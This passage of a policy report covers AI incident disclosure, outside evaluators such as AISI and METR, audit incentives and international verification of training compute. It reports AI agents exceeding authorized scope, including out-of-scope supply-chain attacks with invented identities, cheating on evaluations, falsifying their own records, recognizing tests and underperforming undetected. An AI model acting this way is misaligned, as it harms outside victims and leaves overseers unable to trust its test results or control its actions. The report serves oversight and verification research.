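Developers still deserve credit for disclosing what nobody else was likely to find. Fines alone gave OpenAI little reason to report the Medicare breach, since it was unlikely to get caught. But OpenAI was under close scrutiny after July, and hiding the breach would have hurt the company far more if an employee had leaked it. Whatever the motive, OpenAI's report allowed Australia to repair the portal.

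The AI researcher Toby Walsh told SBS News in July (*'Literally terrifying'*) that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening. Governments that respond to such reports should avoid destroying that goodwill before they have another way to learn about incidents. They could punish a company more severely for withholding an incident it knew about than for discovering one late through its own search.

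### Incidents missing from the table

The table contains only incidents that someone disclosed, so it can't show how often AI agents break into outside systems. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations, but only some of their names are public. The table probably also understates the usual delay before disclosure, because an incident that takes a year to come out would not be in it yet.

The table also makes the developers that search hardest for incidents look worst. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing tests back to November 2025, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of some 50 petabytes of data. A search that large would probably find something. A developer may be missing from the table because it has better safeguards or because it never looked.

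A central body could estimate how many incidents are missing if it received separate reports from developers and victims. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals that they can't all catch. Suppose, with made-up figures, that developers report 60 incidents, victims report 20, and 12 incidents are on both lists. Developers have then found 12 of the victims' 20 incidents, or 60 percent. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total is

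60 / 0.6 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 20 − 12 = 68 different incidents, so about 32 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that developers are equally likely to find an incident whether or not the victim noticed it. This is doubtful, because large, noisy attacks are easier for both sides to detect, and Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI trace the attack to its own agents. Quiet intrusions are more likely to escape both, so the true total would probably be above 100. Making even this rough estimate would require someone to have both lists and recognize when two reports describe the same event.

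## Outside testing and audits of AI developers

Australia's parliamentary committee couldn't check what OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their agents. A few government institutes and private evaluators can check somewhat more by testing developers' models and sometimes reading internal records, but they almost always depend on the developer's consent.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science ministry. Unlike the European Commission, it can't order a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary cooperation. It often tests models before release. As a "trusted testing partner", it can switch off the filters that stop public versions from helping with cyberattacks.

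Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which also works through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a broader scheme for the government to examine models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that scheme as voluntary too.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the European Union launched under another name in 2024. China was not among the founders. The network has no power over developers. Its members compare methods, as they did in Seoul in July 2026, and run joint tests.

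METR is the best-known private evaluator. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Other evaluators, such as Irregular, are businesses.

| Evaluator | Basis for access | What it can test | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
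| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Models before and after release, with or without safeguards | British government | AISI, within its agreements with developers |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Models before and after release | American government | CAISI, within its agreements with developers |
| International network | Cooperation between governments | Whatever its members can obtain | Its members | Its members |
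| METR | A separate agreement with each developer | Anything from a model about to be released to internal models and records | Donors | Varies; some developers can block findings based on confidential material |
| Commercial evaluators | Contracts | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract |

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the report.

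Testers can also cause incidents. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access and its filters off, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed the incident and later tightened its security.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it presented the model as better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond the authorized target of a hacking exercise 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

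AISI had also tested Astra before its release, in a simulation with the cyber filters off. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people build into their own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

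OpenAI described these outside tests in its system card but not in its launch announcement, so anyone who read only the announcement would have learned of the figure of zero but not the attacks. AISI published its own account 25 days after the launch.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results. If Astra had a 29.2 percent chance of going out of scope in each of OpenAI's runs, the probability of even ten clean runs would be 0.708¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The two organizations probably put the model in different situations. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its scenarios, so it was looking for a kind of failure that had already happened.

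The 29.2 percent figure also depends on details of the test. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. AISI showed convincingly that the behavior occurs, but not how often it would occur outside the simulation.

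If B sent A only its developer's test results, the reported zero could be correct and still mislead A. Someone other than the developer had to choose a different test to reveal the problem.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

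The result depended on what METR did with the cheating:

- Counted as failures, the cheating attempts gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Left out, they gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counted as successes, they gave more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. If A and B had agreed to notify each other of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, B could have used the first method to argue that Sol didn't qualify, and A could have used either of the others to argue that it did.

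METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion wasn't entirely independent of the developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR said it had understood this review to be about confidentiality and that the review had changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

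METR also reviews developers' arguments. Anthropic claimed in a February 2026 report that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to a survey of model use that had a small sample and overly coarse questions. The risk may still have been low, but someone who read only Anthropic's report would have been more confident in the claim than the evidence justified.

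### Tests that models pass too easily or recognize

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. On 1 December 2026 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved the test in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

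Once a model passes a test every time, the test can't measure how much more the model could do, so a treaty that named Zero Energy as its danger test would have needed a new test within months. AISI said its results indicate only minimum capabilities. But they may overstate what the models could do to a well-defended company, because the network had no staff responding to attacks and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)).

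Tests of safeguards have a related weakness. Breaking a safeguard proves that it can fail, but testers who don't break it may just have run out of time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Tests of behavior are less reliable still if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 percent of real tasks, but recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers will then see violations in only 1 percent of runs. The probability that they see none in 100 runs is

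0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent

If the model didn't recognize any of the tests, the probability would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. More runs would help somewhat, but if the model recognized every test, no number of runs would reveal the problem.

A model could realistically recognize that it is being tested. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an agent inside a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. Even if a model does not recognize a test, its results may not carry over to other settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators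 test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Car regulators have had the same problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Researchers began to uncover the deception when they measured emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of a model's ordinary work, most of which are held by its developer.

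METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's fairly obvious misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR says that a test before release can't show whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehavior, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's systems.

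### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic gave such access to six METR researchers in October. They received company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

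These are much better terms than METR had for Sol. The main doubt is about capacity. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He says six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

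OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Their work is narrower:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey.
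- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The criticism seems fair, although OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase and plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

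Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, colleagues who heard about the dismissals may now say less to evaluators.

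The White House accord of 29 September extends outside checks to more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed it along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether the company's controls work and report to a committee of the company's board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal requirements. According to Business Standard, it also provides no government-appointed auditor and no common test method.

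The companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board reviews by then. An auditor that reports to the board can get problems fixed, but the accord does not guarantee that a foreign government, or even the American public, will see the findings.

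### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator.

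The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. A random 233 of them entered a new system, and the rest kept hiring auditors as before. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
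- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit, while the true share was 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

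The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Better information might have had much less effect without a regulator ready to act on it.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. AI audits have few of them.

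| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Does anyone recheck its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Not routinely |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central pool | Yes, a random sample |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors | No system announced |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No system announced |
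| White House accord | Each company | Each company hires its own | No system announced |

METR comes closest on payment, but it still needs developers to invite it back. Accenture, a consulting firm and the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, is closer to Gujarat's old system. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

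Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would be difficult in AI because so few organizations can do the work, and METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI. Back-checks look easier, since a second evaluator could repeat a random tenth of the first one's tests, provided the developer kept the exact version of the model and the surrounding software. Evaluators who knew their tests might be repeated might be more careful, even if nobody ever found a mistake.

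Two American states have gone beyond voluntary pledges. Illinois requires audits of AI developers, and California has a registry of auditors. A legal requirement prevents developers from simply declining an audit, and a registry can exclude auditors that lack the skills or have conflicts of interest. But if developers still choose and pay their auditors, those auditors have the same incentive that corrupted audits in Gujarat.

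The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit and a standard way to measure smoke. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is an attempt to supply something similar for AI. It was published by AVERI, a research institute led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, with 47 co-authors. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Most evaluations in 2026 were near the bottom of this scale, and a treaty between rivals would need checks near the top.

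### Would A believe B's institute?

Suppose B's national institute tests B's most capable model and tells A that it can't help anyone build a biological weapon. As with B's endorsement of a developer's report, A would have to take into account the institute's loyalty to B. Since 2025, part of CAISI's job has been to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of a British intelligence agency. A rival country might also wonder what either institute did with a foreign developer's secrets.

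AISI's negative findings about Astra are easier to believe because Britain wants good relations with American AI companies and had little to gain from inventing a fault.

A also doesn't need to trust the institute as much when it can repeat the test itself. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly reported that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. They didn't need Moonshot's permission to test it, because anyone can download the model's weights. China doesn't have to accept the two allied governments' finding, and its own experts can check it by testing the same weights. They can't do this with a model whose weights OpenAI keeps inside the company.

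Joint testing could also reduce mistakes. Suppose one institute misses a dangerous capability 30 percent of the time. If a second is equally good and its errors are independent, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time. But their errors may have a common cause. If the model recognizes any test 20 percent of the time, and each institute otherwise misses the capability 12.5 percent of the time, each still misses it 30 percent of the time overall. The chance that both do is then

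0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21

A third institute would lower this only to about 20 percent. Adding institutes helps more when they use different methods and look for different failures, as AISI and OpenAI did with Astra.

If A's own experts took part, A would also have less reason to fear that B's institute had hidden a bad result. A and B would have to agree in advance how to score cheating, because after the test each would prefer the method that suited it. They might want to keep the questions secret, because a question about pathogens or weapons can reveal sensitive information, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that Google could not see the test prompts in one evaluation by the industry group MLCommons. A and B could use a similar method without handing over the questions or the weights, but A would learn only about the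 model that B brought to the test.

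## International monitoring of AI: proposals and first steps

Outside evaluators can test only the models that a developer gives them. To learn whether B has trained a model that no evaluator has seen, A needs evidence about the computers used for training, which are the part of AI development that outsiders can observe most easily.

### The size of a training run

Under the agreement between A and B, each must announce training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer in B wants to finish such a run in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

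chips needed = 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the run needs

32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 megawatts

That is not much power by industry standards. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computing hardware at the largest site it tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. The run would need about 4 percent of that. A run at the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would need ten times as many chips and 450 megawatts, so it would be much harder to fit into an ordinary data center.

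Suppose the developer already has a powerful model and trains it further on 1,000 chips, perhaps to make it better at breaking into computers. These chips draw 1.4 megawatts, a little over a thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity. In 90 days they perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. If the original training used 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the agreement counts further training toward the total, as the California and New York laws do, the further training puts the model over the threshold, but A could not tell this from outside.

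### What Epoch AI can see from outside

Epoch AI's work gives a good idea of what a monitor could learn without a treaty. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and the large cooling units that AI data centers need. They then estimate the power of the computing hardware, which they call IT power, from the cooling:

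IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. They have also made mistakes. They first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1,500 megawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

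Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the gap between those figures is more than 15 times the 45 megawatts the run needs. A could therefore tell that a site was big enough for an unannounced run, but not whether one had taken place there. The estimates are also of capacity, and a site may use much less power than its capacity allows.

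Epoch AI's database covered about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, though it uses a lower threshold outside the United States. It could miss a 45-megawatt site even if the owner did nothing to hide it. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Even when Epoch AI knows a site well, it may not know who is renting the chips.

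The closest case to A watching B is a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per H100 equivalent, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. A private group made this estimate from another continent, which is encouraging. But Huawei wasn't hiding the site, and the estimate relies partly on the company's own disclosures. A state that wanted to conceal a data center would publish no permits and might disguise the cooling, but A's intelligence agencies have better satellites than those available to Epoch AI.

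B would also want to check any accusation based on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method lacks a detailed explanation of how to analyze the images. A treaty body would need a procedure that both sides' experts could repeat.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Outsiders can use a country's supply of scarce parts to estimate how many chips it could have made. For example, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's future output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent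 of Nvidia's.

A monitor could then balance B's chip accounts much as the IAEA balances plutonium accounts. If B starts with 600,000 chips, makes or imports 500,000 and scraps 100,000, it should have a million. If inspectors find 970,000, then 30,000 are missing, nearly enough for the 90-day run.

The accounts cannot be more accurate than the starting figure. If the monitor's estimate of B's total stock could be wrong by 5 percent, or 50,000 chips, the monitor cannot tell an honest gap in the records from a hidden cluster. Chips that companies bought before the agreement are the hardest to trace because nobody had to register them.

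American export controls may make this accounting harder. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026. Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy and was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The controls may well limit how many chips China has, but a monitor could not use Nvidia's sales records to count the chips that Chinese firms make for themselves.

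### What the proposals would check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides the methods into three groups by what they require. States can use the first group, which includes satellites, with little or no access to the suspected country. The second group requires that country's permission, and the third requires rules about the hardware itself. The table applies these groups to A and B and includes a rough judgment of how ready each method is.

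| Method | What A could learn about B | What it requires | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, trade data and intelligence | The location and approximate size of large sites | Little or no access | In use |
| Chip register with inspections | Whether declared chips are where B says | Access to sites and sales records | Feasible with existing tools, but no international register exists |
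| Power and network sensors | Whether chips behave as if they are training a model | Access to data centers | Sensors exist, but a determined cheat might fool them |
| Limits on connections between chips | Whether chips can work together on a large run | Changes to data centers | Needs testing |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether the chips did what B says they did | A computer that both sides trust | Needs development |
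| Security features inside chips | What a chip has been doing, and perhaps where it is | New chip designs | Probably years away, because old chips would stay in use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Signs of hidden sites or false records | People who are able and willing to talk | Available, but unreliable in a repressive state |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examines several possible agreements and how states could verify them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, says that an ideal scheme would protect both states' most important secrets while showing one that the other is following the rules. IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, says that the report makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. Such assumptions are sensible when planning for rivals, because a scheme that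 works only if the state being checked cooperates would fail when the other state most needed it.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. Having several layers matters because a monitored country might defeat any one of them. The layers that rely on people are the most useful for undeclared sites, since inspectors can't attach devices to chips they haven't found. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that developers have yet to build or seriously test much of the technology.

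Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion about the technology but add that physical access can often substitute for it. If B let inspectors live at its data centers, A would depend less on advanced sensors. A government could therefore start an agreement before the technology was ready, if it wanted one badly enough to accept far more intrusion.

The strictest proposal, also from MIRI, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would stop progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which A and B notify each other. A cluster of 1,000 of the chips in the example could reach that limit in 29 days, so a monitor could not ignore small clusters. The draft therefore requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips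 into a monitored site. Possessing an undeclared cluster above that size would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model on it. This resembles the equipment rule for tankers in that inspectors can see a cluster more easily than a past training run.

A central technical body would check how owners use the chips, for example by measuring a site's power, heat and network traffic from its perimeter. According to the draft, these measurements are only clues.

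*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relies more on existing institutions. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, a power the existing network lacks. Audits would do little about a developer that never declared its training run, so this proposal would still need someone to look for undeclared chips.

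### Checking a run without seeing the model

A developer in B could prove a good deal about a training run while keeping the weights secret. During training, it would regularly save a copy of the model and record the data and instructions it used between copies. It would give the monitor only a short digital fingerprint of each file. Nobody can work out the file from its fingerprint, but if the developer later changes the file, the fingerprint will no longer match.

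The monitor would then choose some intervals at random. For each one, the developer would load the opening copy, the data and the instructions into a sealed computer that both sides had inspected. The computer would repeat the training and compare the result with the closing copy. It would report only whether the two matched and how many operations the work had taken, and the files would never leave B.

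Suppose the developer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into 1,000 intervals. In 50 of them, it actually used the chips for a forbidden model and made up the records. By the formula that nuclear inspectors use for containers, the monitor needs to check about

1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/50)) ≈ 45 intervals

to have a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one false one. Repeating 45 intervals takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so 10,000 chips would need about 13 days. That is affordable for a state, but the "sealed computer" would have to be a sizable data center in its own right.

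Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so an honest repetition may not match exactly, and the monitor has to allow small differences without allowing cheating. The method also shows only that the declared work took place. If the developer did that work more efficiently than it admitted, it could use the remaining time for undeclared work. For example, if chips could run at 50 percent of their top speed but the developer said they ran at 40 percent, they would be free a fifth of the time.

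### How better methods could weaken the limits

Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The developer would need about 400 chips for 90 days instead of 32,000, and they would draw less power than many office buildings. A and B would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the monitor would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters.

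For this reason, MIRI's draft agreement also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This may be necessary if the aim is to stop progress altogether, but research is much harder to observe than chips, because satellite images can't reveal a few people working at a whiteboard. The inspections might resemble the ones that drug companies resisted under the BWC.

To prevent distributed training of large models, MIRI's draft proposes limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips training one model must keep exchanging updates, while chips answering customers' questions can mostly work in separate groups, so customers would still get their answers. For example, if a model's updates fill 2,000 gigabytes and the connection carries one gigabit per second, each exchange takes about 4.4 hours, and training that requires 100,000 exchanges would take about 50 years.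 The same connection could carry some 30,000 short text answers every second.

But engineers have developed methods that let each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. If the groups exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the exchanges take 37 days in total. The developer may lose some efficiency, but the limit no longer prevents the run. The same methods would help a developer spread a run over many small sites that satellites might miss.

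### Speed, security and political will

A monitor would also have little time to warn A. If all of New Carlisle's power went to chips like those in the example, the site could complete 10²⁶ operations in about four days and 10²⁷ in about 39 days. Inspectors who came once a quarter would learn of either run after it had ended. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the time available is likely to shrink.

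Monitoring equipment could become a target. A device that can read the traffic inside a data center could help a spy steal a model, and a chip that reports to a foreign monitor might have a flaw that lets someone disable it in a crisis. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that withstand highly capable AI. This concern no longer seems remote, since agents falsified parts of their own records during the Hugging Face attack.

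These problems are serious, but most make monitoring less reliable rather than useless. A limit on large runs could still slow a rival and give A some warning, even if small runs escaped. Lack of political will is a more immediate obstacle. MIRI's draft accepts that governments don't yet want such an agreement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

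A lack of political will and a lack of verification methods can reinforce each other. Governments have little reason to pay for verification research when they don't expect an agreement, and they can dismiss an agreement because nobody could verify it. Verification research could therefore be worth funding before governments are ready to negotiate.

### Scientific panels

Two international bodies already pool knowledge about advanced AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews the published evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them, but does not make policy recommendations.

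The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a wider range of subjects, including jobs, human rights and culture. It has 40 members from 37 countries, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that the members serve in a personal capacity and that the first full report is due in 2027.

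Neither body monitors anyone's conduct. In the rational design school's terms, both reduce uncertainty about the state of the world, but A's main problem is uncertainty about B's behavior. The UN panel could help A and B decide whether 10²⁶ operations is a sensible threshold, but it couldn't tell A what B trained last month, because it has no right to enter a data center or see a developer's records.

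The panel reported that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). An agreement between these two countries could thus cover most of the known large machines. The panel also warned that many countries can't independently evaluate the most advanced systems. These countries would gain the most from a central monitoring body that did this for them.

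The panel includes only findings that have broad scientific consensus, which makes its reports credible but slow. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel itself says that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel can keep to its "strictly scientific, non-political mandate," because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves politics. Having such a panel accuse governments would make this problem worse, and a government that feared an accusation might stop its scientists from taking part.

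### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have come closest to an arrangement for telling each other about AI incidents, though progress was slow. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap." Still, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

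Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. This avoided the dispute that had derailed the talks in 2024.

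Five days later, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. The quoted passages don't define an incident.

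How much the governments use the channel will depend on which events the definition covers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would qualify under Triolo's version but probably not under Chan's.

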